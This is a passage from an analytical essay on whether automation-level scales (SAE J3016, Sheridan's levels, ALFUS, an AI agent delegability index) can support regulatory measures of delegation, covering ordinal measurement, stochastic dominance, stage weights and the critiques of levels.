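A regulator could still challenge some claims. In one of the standard's examples, a feature does not qualify as Level 4 because it occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. Design documents and staffing records could reveal this reliance, even though a road test might not.

### Section 8.3: "nominal, rather than ordinal"

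Section 8.3 states that levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal" and never fractional. According to Stayton and Stilgoe, SAE added the statement that levels are nominal in 2018, after people had strained the framework by using it as a ranking. SAE International explains that the numbers imply no order of merit, technical sophistication or deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2.

If "nominal" has Stevens's meaning here, a regulator could count the features at each level but not average the levels, and the clause immediately rules out $D$.

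It probably claims too much, though, because levels could rank things other than merit, sophistication and deployment. The five questions order them by how much of the driving the system does, and for this attribute the levels look ordinal. From Level 0 to Level 4, each step keeps the system's existing tasks and adds another, and SAE itself describes a "step-wise progression through the levels".

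The levels still have no defined distances between them. Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 has the car both steer and control its speed, while the driver keeps watching the road. Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 allows the driver to stop watching. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 only adds places where the system can drive, since it already did all the driving at Level 4. Evenly spaced scores would add 0.2 to $D$ for each of these steps.

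SAE prohibits fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 because each level strictly divides the roles between user and system, and a fraction would leave users unsure which role they had. A person who is told that a car is at Level 2.5 does not know whether to watch the road. Similarly, a Level 3 feature that can nearly always bring itself to a safe stop is not a "partial" Level 4 feature. Wendling insisted that "There are no in-betweens!", but Kim and colleagues reproduce advertisements from the suppliers ZF and Mobileye for "L2+" systems.

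The clause does not strictly forbid averaging levels over many trips, because such an average is not the level of any feature. But the average has the same problem. An hour at Level 0 and an hour at Level 4 average to Level 2, where a driver supervises a car that steers itself, even though nobody did that in either hour.

### Section 8.4: one level per feature

Section 8.4 makes the levels mutually exclusive. A traffic-jam feature is Level 4 if it can perform the fallback whenever necessary, and Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a person to do so. The same car can have features at several levels, but to the user they engage one after another.

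On paper, each stretch of driving has exactly one level, which helps regulators, who need levels that people can tell apart. But the cut-offs between levels are sharp. Wendling gave the example of a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder when something fails, but cannot do so on a bridge that has no shoulder. That car is at Level 3, the same level as a car that always needs a person to perform the fallback. A manufacturer could therefore remove most of the remaining human work without changing the level, and then move up a level by dealing with the last few bridges.

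*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of the use of the levels in US policy, objects to sections 8.2 and 8.4 because of their effect on drivers. If levels reflect design intent and one car can switch between several of them, drivers have more possible states to keep track of and are less certain which one the car is in.

### What the levels leave out

Using software to make strategic choices, such as the destination, route or departure time, does not affect the SAE level. SAE International acknowledges that a ride-hailing fleet may automate some of these choices, but treats them as part of the wider job of driving, which the user determines. Two robotaxi companies could both operate at Level 4 even if human dispatchers decide which neighbourhoods get cars at one company and software decides at the other.

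**Momentary interventions.** The levels cover only systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis, meaning both during and between events on the road. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify, so a car with only this feature is at Level 0. Yet the system brakes without waiting for consent, which would put it at about level 7 on the 2000 list. Conventional cruise control is also at Level 0, because it holds a set speed without reacting to other vehicles.

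Wendling described a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If a person in an operations centre steers the car around the vehicle with a joystick, the car is at Level 3. If the person sends instructions that the car carries out, it is at Level 4. A human makes the awkward decision to cross the line in both cases, but the Level 4 rating doesn't reflect this.

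A higher SAE level does not always mean that a system can drive in a wider range of conditions. SAE International calls the division of roles and the operating conditions "orthogonal", meaning that either can change without the other, but acknowledges that the levels combine them for simplicity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, may be at Level 3 although it is much harder to build. If the levels are scored at even intervals from 0 to 1, the shuttle gets 0.8 and the open-road system gets 0.6.

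SAE answers that an accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its domain, except at Levels 0 and 5. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) turns this into a code that starts with the level, followed by fields such as country, other road users, road types and weather. It mainly criticizes using SAE levels as the only way to tell driving systems apart. Such a code would be better evidence about $D$ than the level alone, but a regulator would still have to decide how much weight to give a snowy road.

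### The driver who does not respond

Level 3 has attracted the most specific technical criticism. Kim and colleagues cite Inagaki and Sheridan (2019), who used Sheridan's ten levels to examine what happens when a Level 3 system signals the driver to take over and the driver does nothing.

Their starting point was the 2016 edition, under which the system switches off an appropriate time after its request. They compared this with a system that switches off only once the driver has taken over, and otherwise keeps control as best it can. Let $p$ be the probability that the driver takes over, $a$ the benefit if so, $b$ the benefit of the system coping by itself, and $c$ the cost of a moving car that nobody controls. The expected values of the two designs are:

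$$U_{\text{timed}} = pa - (1-p)c \qquad U_{\text{waiting}} = pa + (1-p)b$$

The waiting design is better by $(1-p)(b+c)$, which is positive whenever the driver might fail to respond. This comparison assumes that drivers are equally likely to respond to both systems. Drivers might make less effort to respond to the waiting design if they know the car can operate safely without them, but the timed design would need a much higher response rate to make up for leaving a car uncontrolled.

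Inagaki and Sheridan argued that the scale had no level for the better design, which fell between Level 3, where the person performs the fallback, and Level 4, where the person does not have to do anything. They proposed either adding an intermediate level or rewriting Level 3.

The 2021 edition partly answers them. It allows a Level 3 feature to perform the fallback in some circumstances. It also allows a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane if the person does not respond, though this is outside the scope of the levels. A system that can always reach a safe stop is at Level 4, even if it first alerts the person to resume driving. The waiting design therefore now fits at Level 3 or Level 4, depending on how reliably it can stop safely. But Level 3 still covers both a car that stops itself when the driver is asleep and a car that does not, and that difference could matter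 more to the people inside than a whole level.

### Is the ladder itself the problem?

Stayton and Stilgoe, who spent three years interviewing and working with developers of self-driving cars, argue that numbering the levels encourages people to think that automation increases in a straight line, that it simply replaces human work and that more of it is better. Level 3, for example, may be harder to engineer than Level 4 because the car has to hand control over to a person. Developers often describe this as a surprise because they expect difficulty to rise with the level number.

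Stayton and Stilgoe also think Level 5 makes no sense as a goal, since every real system depends on its surroundings. Driverless trains work because their tracks are closed to other traffic. Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and the low-speed shuttles at Heathrow Airport are both called Level 4, although they have little in common. They would drop numbered levels and instead describe the conditions each system needs, including roads and infrastructure.

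Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, classifies automation by what the person in the car has to do. His four modes are driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing, according to autoevolution's *AV Safety Expert Proposes a New Classification for Autonomy Levels*. Driver assistance can include anti-lock brakes, which SAE's levels exclude, and a separate mode for testing avoids the dispute over prototypes. *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from the public education campaign PAVE, presents the modes as complementing, rather than replacing, the engineering use of SAE levels. The modes would give a regulator fewer but clearer categories, with no more information about the distances between them.

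Defenders of J3016 mostly reply that critics expect too much of it. Wendling called it a convention that "could be other than it is", written for engineers, not the general public, and pointed out that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) accepts that some of the criticism is reasonable but considers the levels a solid basis that should be improved rather than replaced.

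*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), SAE's ten-year review, defends the standard by showing how it has changed. It began as a common technical vocabulary, and was later expanded to give more weight to human roles and then to cover fleet operations and remote assistance. This is a fair reply to the complaint that SAE ignores its critics, although it comes from SAE's own publishing arm. The review also acknowledges that the standard has struggled to accommodate hybrid visions of driving automation. Being open to revision is useful in a vocabulary, but it would be a nuisance if a tax were based on the levels, because a new edition could change what companies owe even if their cars stayed the same.

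Kim and colleagues, drawing partly on a workshop with seven experts, conclude that it is hard to propose a clearly better taxonomy. They suggest separating what a system can do, and where, from what the person is responsible for. They also report that policymakers use the levels to explain the technology to the public, but often switch to specific features and requirements when writing rules.

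## What arithmetic the levels allow

Suppose a regulator uses the ten-level list published in 2000 to compare two firms. Firm A makes half its decisions at level 1, where people work without assistance, and half at level 10, where the computer acts without human input. Firm B makes all its decisions at level 6, where the computer acts unless someone vetoes the action in time.

Evenly spaced scores follow the formula $s(l) = (l-1)/9$, so level 1 scores 0, level 6 scores 5/9 and level 10 scores 1. The delegation quantity $D$ is then 0.50 for firm A and 0.56 for firm B. But a regulator who thinks a veto leaves people most of the control might score level 6 at 0.3 and adjust the scores around it so that each level still scores higher than the one below. Firm B would then drop to 0.30, while firm A would stay at 0.50 because none of its decisions are at levels between 1 and 10.

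Both scorings preserve the order of the levels, so the order alone does not settle which firm delegates more. The answer depends on whether level 6 scores more or less than one half, that is, whether an officer with a veto is closer to an officer working unaided or to no officer at all. Even with a perfect record of every decision at both firms, the regulator could not determine which one delegates more.

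The median does not require scores, but it is a poor substitute. If 51% of firm A's decisions were at level 1 and the rest at level 10, its median would be 1, but if only 49% were at level 1, its median would be 10.

### Rankings that survive any scoring

Some comparisons don't depend on the scores. Firm C makes 20% of its decisions at level 1, 30% at level 6 and 50% at level 10. Firm A would match firm C if it moved 30% of its decisions from level 1 to level 6. Anyone who accepts the order of the levels must agree that this change would not reduce delegation.

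The general rule uses cumulative shares. Let $F_X(k)$ be the share of firm X's decisions at level $k$ or above.

| Firm | $F(k)$ for levels 2 to 6 | $F(k)$ for levels 7 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 80% | 50% |

Firm X's $D$ is at least as high as firm Y's under every order-preserving scoring if and only if X's cumulative share is at least as high as Y's at every level.

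To prove this, let $d_k = s(k) - s(k-1)$ be the rise in score from one level to the next. Every $d_k$ is positive, because higher levels score more. A decision at level 6 collects the five rises from $d_2$ to $d_6$, and a decision at level 10 collects all nine. Each rise $d_k$ therefore counts once for every decision at level $k$ or above, which gives

$$D_X = s(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{10} d_k \, F_X(k)$$

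and, for two firms,

$$D_X - D_Y = \sum_{k=2}^{10} d_k \, [F_X(k) - F_Y(k)].$$

If none of the brackets is negative, the sum cannot be negative either, whatever the rises are. But if X's cumulative share is lower than Y's at some level $m$, X can come out lower. This happens when the scores jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at level $m$ and hardly change anywhere else, because the negative bracket at $m$ then outweighs all the others. The condition that no bracket is negative is therefore necessary as well as sufficient. Economists call it first-order stochastic dominance and use it to compare gambles without having to agree on how much an extra euro is worth.

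Firm C passes this test against firm A. Firm B fails it against both of the others, because its cumulative share is higher up to level 6 and lower from level 7. Three possible scores for level 6 show the difference:

| Score of level 6 | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Firm C is never below firm A, while firm B can come last, second or first.

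This kind of ranking doesn't show how large the gap is. Firm C exceeds firm A by 0.3 times the score of level 6, which could be almost nothing or almost 0.3. A regulator could use the rule to check whether a firm has delegated more than it did last year, but not to work out how much more tax firm C should pay than firm A. A limit on the cumulative share, such as no more than 10% of decisions at level 7 or above, needs no scores, though someone would still have to choose the level and the percentage.

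Partial agreement about the scores also allows some comparisons. If everyone accepts that level 6 scores somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, firm B scores at least as high as firm A. A regulator could then publish a score of 0.50 for A and ranges of 0.50 to 0.80 for B and 0.65 to 0.74 for C, but it still couldn't rank B against C.

### An index that reports cumulative shares

The Agent Delegability Index grades how much of people's work AI agents could take over. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, applied it to 18,796 task statements from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. The index has four levels:

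| Level | What the agent can do | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | Nothing substantial | The whole task |
| L1, augmentation | Help with drafts, searches or suggestions | Performing the task, with help at each step |
| L2, partial delegation | Execute substantial parts from start to finish | At least one essential step, or reviewing and correcting the work |
| L3, full delegation | Complete the whole task to a competent worker's standard | Assigning the task and accepting the result |

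Two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task. Where they disagreed, the lower level counted. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño then weighted the tasks within each occupation, and the occupations by employment in 146 countries. They report that 35.2% of task time worldwide is at L2 or above, and 2.5% is at L3.

These are cumulative shares, so they don't require a judgment about how far apart the levels are, as an average would. If L3 scored 1 and the two lowest levels scored 0, the world's $D$ could range from 0.025 to 0.352, depending on the score for partial delegation.

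Shares can still be compared across country income groups. The share at L2 or above is 48.7% in high-income countries, 35.0% in upper-middle-income countries, 28.3% in lower-middle-income countries and 22.5% in low-income countries. The share at L3 falls in the same order, from 3.7% to 2.7%, 1.8% and 1.1%. Any order-preserving scoring that treats L0 and L1 alike will therefore rank the four groups in this order. Extending this result to scorings that separate L0 from L1 would also require comparing the shares at L1 or above.

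The raters seem to agree well. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.77 between the two models and 0.85 between their consensus and a blind human rating of 300 tasks. The human rating and the consensus gave exactly the same level to 71.0% of those tasks. A third model, Claude Opus 5.5, searched the web for evidence while rating 1,500 tasks. Its kappa with the consensus was 0.87, and it gave the same level to 80.8% of the tasks.

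Yet the share at L2 or above is 35.3% according to Sonnet alone and 51.4% according to Haiku alone. Kappa can still be 0.77 because these kappas weight disagreements by the square of their distance. A disagreement of one level counts only a ninth as much as a disagreement of three, but if it falls between L1 and L2, it changes whether the task is included in the headline figure. This version of kappa also treats the levels as evenly spaced, which is the assumption that cumulative shares were supposed to avoid. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 between the two models, an agreement statistic that they calculated for ordinal data.

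The human check is weaker than it looks from its kappa. A co-author led the rating with help from students, and nobody recorded who rated which task, so there is no way to tell how much the human raters disagreed with each other. The human raters placed 50 tasks at L3, and the models placed 42 of those at L2. Most of this disagreement was about whether a person still has to check the agent's work.

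The wording of the models' instructions affected their ratings even more than the choice of model did. When the instructions described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of tasks it placed at L2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8% in a sample of 1,500. A regulator who relied on such ratings would have to specify the prompt in law, or at least publish it.

The index also differs from $D$ because it grades what publicly available agents could do in October 2026, regardless of what employers do or what the law allows. An agent might be able to complete a task that nobody delegates, because delegating it costs too much or because no one wants to answer for the result. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore call the index an upper bound on delegation. That holds only if employers never delegate work that agents do badly. A bank that lets poor software refuse loans has delegated those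 decisions, even if a rater would score them very low. Across occupations, the index correlates with observed use of Claude at 0.69, so it is some guide to where people use AI, but it could not supply the level $l_i$ of any actual decision.

### Weighting by stakes

The cumulative-share rule still works when some decisions matter more than others, provided the regulator replaces each firm's share of decisions with its share of the total weight. But weighting the decisions can reverse a ranking that would hold under any choice of scores.

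Suppose firms A and C are both lenders, and each makes 100 loan decisions. The levels are the same as before, but the loans differ in size.

| Firm | Level 1 | Level 6 | Level 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 loans of €20,000 | None | 50 loans of €60,000 | €4 million |
| C | 20 loans of €50,000 | 30 loans of €50,000 | 50 loans of €10,000 | €3 million |

Measured in euros, firm A has 75% of its lending at level 10, so its cumulative share is 75% at every level from 2 up. Firm C's cumulative share is 67% from level 2 to level 6 and 17% from level 7 up. Firm A therefore delegates more than firm C under every order-preserving scoring, although counting decisions gave the opposite result. Both results are correct, because the count measures how many applicants deal with software and the euro total measures how much money the software controls.

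Regulators have good reason to keep weights and scores separate. If a regulator gives level 10 an especially high score because unsupervised mistakes can be serious, and then weights each decision by the damage a mistake would do, it counts the same concern twice.

Weights can have the same measurement problem as levels. The Agent Delegability Index weights tasks within an occupation by importance times frequency, using surveys of US workers. Importance is a rating from 1 to 5, and frequency is one of seven categories, from yearly or less to hourly or more. Multiplying them treats both numbers as quantities, so an hourly task counts as seven times as frequent as a yearly one, although it occurs roughly two thousand times in a working year. The weights therefore measure "task time" only loosely. The problem makes little difference here, because giving every task the same weight changes the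 headline figure only from 35.2% to 38.6%.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also had the models directly estimate what percentage of each task's working time an agent could take over. The weighted average was 29.5%. Percentages of time have equal intervals and a true zero, so they can validly be averaged without assigning scores to the levels. They are hard to get right, though, because they are a language model's guesses rather than measured times.

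### Comparing profiles

A profile, with one level for each stage, adds another choice. Two banks might have the profiles (9, 9, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 7, 7), which give the levels for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At the first bank, software collects and interprets the credit records almost unaided, but an officer makes the decision and does most of the work of carrying it out. At the second, officers gather and interpret most of the information themselves, and software then decides, sends the letter and informs the officers.

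With evenly spaced scores and equal weights for the stages, the first bank has a $D$ of 0.50 and the second 0.44. If deciding and acting together get 60% of the weight instead of 50%, the first bank drops to 0.42 and the second rises to 0.49. The order of the two banks therefore depends on a decision about how much each stage matters.

One profile outranks another without stage weights only if it is at least as high at every stage. Only about 18% of pairs would meet this condition if all four levels in both profiles were random. Real systems should meet it more often, since designers who automate one stage often automate others. To compare whole firms, a regulator could apply the cumulative-share rule at each stage separately. If one firm passes at all four stages, it ranks at least as high for any stage weights and any order-preserving scores, as long as the regulator adds the stage scores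 together.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how often real profiles can be ranked. Its method grades AI agents by inspecting the code that connects a language model to its tools, without running the agent. Three researchers assessed ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how easily people can observe it.

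Much of this information is in the settings. For instance, one AutoGen setting determines whether an agent consults the user at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Raters also checked whether an application runs code inside a Docker container, which prevents the agent from directly altering the machine it runs on.

Cihon and colleagues published the levels for each attribute and did not add them up. Under the at-least-as-high condition, 20 of the 45 possible pairs of applications can be ranked or have identical profiles, and 25 cannot be ranked. AutoGen Studio, for example, is at least as high as Composio on all five attributes. But it cannot be ranked against Letta, because Letta's agents interact with fewer limits while its users get a better view of what the agents are doing. This is a small test, with only ten applications, and its three levels produce more ties than a ten-level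 scale would.

The three raters had an overall kappa of 0.64, but agreement ranged from 0.67 for how agents interact to 0.30 for the actions they can take. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes it harder to work out from the code what an agent can do. Raters can also learn little from the code about how important a consultation is. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of retrieving information is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

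Factories have used two-dimensional profiles. In *Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, Frohm, Lindström and colleagues (2008) proposed separate seven-step scales for physical and cognitive automation. On the physical scale, a power tool ranks above bare hands. The cognitive scale covers the information and control a worker gets, such as instructions or a warning.

In *Quantifying Levels of Automation*, Fasth (2012) combined the scales into a grid of 49 cells and recorded which cell each assembly task belonged to. The 49 is the number of possible combinations, not a maximum score. At seven stations where workers prepared car engines, 62% of tasks for the most time-consuming model and 64% for the most common one were in the lowest cell, where people work by hand and from experience. About a quarter of the tasks had cognitive support at level 5, often lights that showed which part to pick.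 Averaging the levels would have suggested that most workers had a little support, when they usually had either none or a lot.

At another factory, Fasth compared a robot cell, at level 6 for physical and 5 for cognitive automation, with a worker and a fixture, at levels 5 and 3. The robot cell is higher on both scales, so it is clearly more automated, but that did not make it the better choice. The factory gained flexibility from having both, and its possible output ranged from 152 to 296 products depending on how it combined them.

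### What happened when engineers tried to combine the numbers

A working group on autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles, sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made a more ambitious attempt at a total. Its framework, ALFUS, grades a vehicle on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) explain the extra axes with the example of a washing machine, which needs no human during a wash cycle but which few people would consider highly autonomous.

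Each axis has several metrics, and the score for the axis is their weighted average. In principle, another weighted average could combine the three axes into one index, but after 17 workshops the general consensus was that such an index would be "over simplified". Huang and colleagues point out that scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) all add up to 15, and leave open whether the sum means anything. The three sets of scores could describe very different vehicles. A regulator of delegation would be more concerned about a vehicle that scores 8 for human independence on a simple mission than about one that scores 5 on a mission of medium difficulty.

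Even averaging within an axis caused problems. In an example of the group's scoring tool, a subtask gets 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2. The tool calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2)/2 = 7.8. It divides by the number of metrics, whereas an ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights and give 7.1. With the tool's formula and the same weights, two perfect scores of 10 would produce an 11. Elsewhere, Huang and colleagues list as an open question whether the weights should add up to a fixed number. Until they had better guidelines, they allowed only weights of 0 or 1, which in practice means deciding whether a metric is relevant.

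ALFUS also includes an alternative to averaging. Huang and colleagues suggest using the lower of a vehicle's scores for perception and tactical behaviour, because a vehicle with poor perception probably can't support complex tactical behaviour. Averaging would let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in the other. For loans, a regulator might similarly want the highest level in the profile rather than the mean, because an officer's right to approve every decision is worth less if software has already filtered out most of the relevant information.

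Taking the minimum or maximum across stages requires a 7 at one stage to mean as much delegation as a 7 at another, though it doesn't require equal distances between levels. The stage-by-level model does not establish that levels are comparable in this way. For two banks with levels (9, 9, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 7, 7), the maximum would rank the first bank higher, even though officers there make all the decisions.

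Some of the ALFUS metrics avoid the problem, such as the share of mission time that people spend intervening and the share of the mission plan that they prepare in advance. These are ordinary percentages, and zero means none. But time spent intervening doesn't measure influence. A person who spends five seconds of an hour-long flight deciding whether to fire a weapon has intervened for 0.14% of the mission.

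### Where the weights could come from

The simplest way to get stage weights is to have experts make trade-offs. Suppose a lending expert gives 100 points to moving the deciding stage from level 1 to level 10, and judges the same move to be worth 60 points for acting, 30 for analysing and 10 for acquiring information. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. With these weights, the (9, 9, 2, 2) bank has a $D$ of 0.27 and the (3, 3, 7, 7) bank 0.58. The same technique can produce scores for the levels.

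This method assumes that experts share a concept of delegation and can judge it in numbers. An expert who worries about hidden filtering of information might reverse the weights, and the average of the two experts' answers would then represent a view that neither holds. The results are at least easy to explain in court, since the regulator can show who gave which answer.

*Conjoint measurement*, which the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, only requires the experts to say which of two profiles involves more delegation, or that the two are equal. If their answers are consistent enough, the distances between levels can be derived from them.

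For example, suppose experts judge (3, 3, 5, 2) equal to (3, 3, 4, 5). Raising the deciding stage from 4 to 5 must then add as much as raising the acting stage from 2 to 5. If they also judge (3, 3, 6, 2) equal to (3, 3, 5, 5), then raising the deciding stage from 5 to 6 adds that same amount. The two steps in deciding are therefore equal in size, although nobody estimated either one.

The crucial assumption is independence, meaning that if two profiles share a level at some stage, changing that shared level must not change which profile ranks higher. Delegation might well violate this. Suppose one system has level 7 for deciding and 3 for acting, and another has 4 and 8. Experts might rank the first higher when officers gather their own information in both. But if software chooses everything the officers see in both, the experts might think the decision is largely delegated anyway, and rank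 the second higher because it does more of the acting. No fixed stage weights could reproduce both rankings.

Conjoint measurement can reveal such a failure, whereas an expert who assigns points will always produce a set of weights. But with only ten levels per stage, experts may never find exact ties, so their answers would only narrow the scores to ranges. A panel that votes on each pair of profiles could also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

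Regulators could instead base the scores on observed effects. Suppose loan officers change 20% of the software's proposals when they have to approve each one, but only 2% when they only have a veto. Scoring each arrangement by the share of proposals that go through unchanged would give 0.80 for approval and 0.98 for the veto. These scores are based on behaviour rather than opinion, and they have a true zero.

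But officers might leave 98% of proposals unchanged either because they aren't reading them or because the software is nearly always right. A bank that improved its software would appear to have delegated more, even if its officers examined every file as carefully as before. The method also assumes that an effect measured at one bank applies to others. If it doesn't, each bank needs its own scores, and the level becomes unnecessary because the regulator could report how often people change the outcome instead.

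Harm is the most obvious basis for a tax, with higher charges for arrangements that cause more damage. A regulator would have to compare losses at different levels for the same type of decision, since firms may reserve the highest levels for their easiest cases. The resulting scores would also measure risk rather than delegation. After the Cali crash, Inagaki proposed that an aircraft's speed brake retract automatically, which would raise the level of automation but probably reduce harm. The automatic brake would therefore need a lower score than the manual one. If scores can fall as levels rise, they no longer preserve the order of the levels, and a firm with a larger share of its decisions at or above every level could have a lower total.

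## Where researchers found the levels ambiguous

All of these calculations require someone to assign a level to each decision in a list. Many human-factors researchers doubt that anyone can do this consistently, and some would abolish levels altogether.

Most of the researchers' criticism is that levels give designers poor guidance about what to automate. That matters little to a regulator, because inspectors don't design a bank's software. The claim that levels cannot classify existing systems is more serious, because if it is true, two careful inspectors could calculate different values of the delegation quantity $D$ for the same bank.

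### The Pentagon's advisers reject levels

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the US Department of Defense abandon "levels of autonomy". The report came from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. The task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of the levels.

The task force thought the armed forces made too little use of proven automation, such as software that lands a drone or flies it home when it loses contact with its operator. It objected to levels mainly as a guide to design because, in its view, they draw attention to the computer and away from how the computer and its operator work together. It found that treating levels as a roadmap had produced machines with specific functions rather than systems that could cope with surprises.

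Another of its reasons concerns classification. The levels imply that a vehicle can operate at one level for a whole mission. In practice, several functions run at once, some delegated and some not, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time.

The Defense Science Board proposed a framework with three views of a system: which people in the chain of command share which functions with computers, how that sharing changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the designers make. For example, software that gives more precise results in familiar situations may be more brittle in unfamiliar ones. The framework has no scores, so a regulator could not calculate a total from it.

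Yet the task force also called autonomy a "continuum", running from complete human control of all decisions to high-level supervision of a computer that performs many functions. If autonomy is a continuum, there is something for $D$ to measure, and the levels are a crude measure of it.

### What the level belongs to

Suppose a drone is watching a road. Its software flies it between set points and reports its position (level 7 on the ten-level list published in 2000). The operator picks which vehicles to follow from the software's shortlist (level 3), and a team leader plans the route without any software (level 1). A rater who thinks of the drone as a flying machine might give it a 7, while one who thinks of its mission of following vehicles might give it a 3.

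Defenders of the scale reasonably reply that Sheridan and Verplank's table described one elementary decision, so a rater should record all three levels rather than choose one. Even the Board partly accepts this. In a passage of its report quoted in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), it says that people often "incorrectly" interpret Sheridan's scale as implying that a vehicle operates at a single level.

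But someone still has to define what counts as one decision. Suppose software recommends an answer to each loan application and a loan officer then decides. This is level 4, which scores 0.33 if scores are evenly spaced. If the bank also lists the identity check and the affordability calculation as decisions, both made by software at level 10, its unweighted $D$ rises to 0.78. If it instead adds three small choices that the officer makes unaided, such as the date of the first repayment, $D$ falls to 0.08. So a regulator would have to fix the list of decisions in advance.

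Bradshaw and colleagues also object that the levels equate different kinds of work. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off by itself belongs near the top of the scale, alongside software that refuses loans by itself. This is less of a problem for $D$, since the regulator can give the thermostat a tiny weight.

### Autopilots that don't form a ladder

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), quote a 2013 report to the FAA on how crews use automated flight systems. Some airlines had started with policies that arranged the automation in a simple hierarchy of levels. With experience, they concluded that the hierarchy "does not exist", because pilots switch the features on independently and in different combinations. They then rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

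One pilot might work the throttle by hand and let the autopilot steer, while another leaves the throttle to the automation and steers by hand, following cues on a display. One rater could place the first aircraft higher on a levels-of-automation scale because steering is the larger job. Another could place the second aircraft higher because its pilot is also taking advice from a computer.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of nuclear plants, report a similar problem in the process industries. They call it "a speculative endeavour" to assign a level to a plant's configuration of protection systems, controllers, scripts and programs.

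The usual defence is to grade each function separately, as the stage-by-level model does for the stages of a task. That would give the two aircraft clear but different profiles, so a regulator would still need weights to rank them.

### Systems that change level

Suppose a bank's software asks an officer to approve each refusal while fewer than 50 applications are waiting, but when the queue is longer, it sends refusals by itself and informs the officer afterwards. An inspector would record level 5 when the queue is short and level 7 when it is long.

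A log of each decision settles most of this disagreement. If officers approved 700 of the year's 1,000 refusals and the software sent the other 300 on its own, $D$ for those refusals is 0.51, between the 0.44 and 0.67 that the two inspectors would have calculated.

However, the log does not record the decision to switch. The software makes that decision here, so the bank has also delegated deciding when to delegate. If a manager made it each time, the log could look the same, although people would have more control. One rater might treat the switch as a separate decision with its own level, while another might ignore it because no applicant receives a letter about it.

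### Stages that overlap

The stage-by-level model has a similar difficulty with work that doesn't happen in order. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels encourage people to think of simultaneous activity as sequential.

Suppose loan software flags a payslip as doubtful and, without asking anyone, writes to the applicant for another one. The letter gathers information, but it is also an action that the applicant has to respond to. The invented lending expert above gives acquiring information a weight of 0.05 and acting a weight of 0.30. A level 7 for the letter therefore adds 0.03 to $D$ if the rater classifies it as acquiring information, and 0.20 if as acting.

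Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens acknowledged in 2000 that their four stages simplify how people process information, and that the stages of most tasks overlap in time. They wanted to give designers a simple starting point, and the simplification is reasonable for that purpose.

A regulator would also need a coding rule. One possible rule would count anything done to obtain information as acquiring it, so a drone that decided to circle someone's house for an hour, filming, would be coded as taking no action.

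### Planning footsteps together

Some work is hard to divide between people and machines. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, have long argued that designers should think about how people and machines depend on each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) that all the usual approaches to human-robot cooperation relied on levels of autonomy.

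Their alternative is *interdependence analysis*. The analyst splits a job into parts and asks how well each party could do each part alone and how the other could help. The analyst then works out what the parties must be able to observe and predict about each other, and what they must be able to tell each other, for that help to work.

One of the researchers' examples is planning footsteps for a walking robot. The table below applies the method to a robot that has to cross rubble. The entries are illustrative.

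| Part of the job | What the robot can do | What the operator can do | How they depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the ground | Measure the height and slope of each block | Notice on camera that a block looks loose | The operator can make the robot's picture more reliable |
| Place the steps | Propose a complete path in seconds | Place each step by hand, slowly | Either can do it, and each can improve the other's work |
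| Check balance | Calculate whether it would stay upright | Only guess | The operator needs the robot |
| Walk | Move its legs | Stop the robot | The operator can prevent a fall but cannot do the walking |

Suppose a walking robot proposes twelve footsteps, and the operator moves two of them off a loose block. The robot recalculates its balance, shifts another footstep to compensate, and starts walking once the operator agrees.

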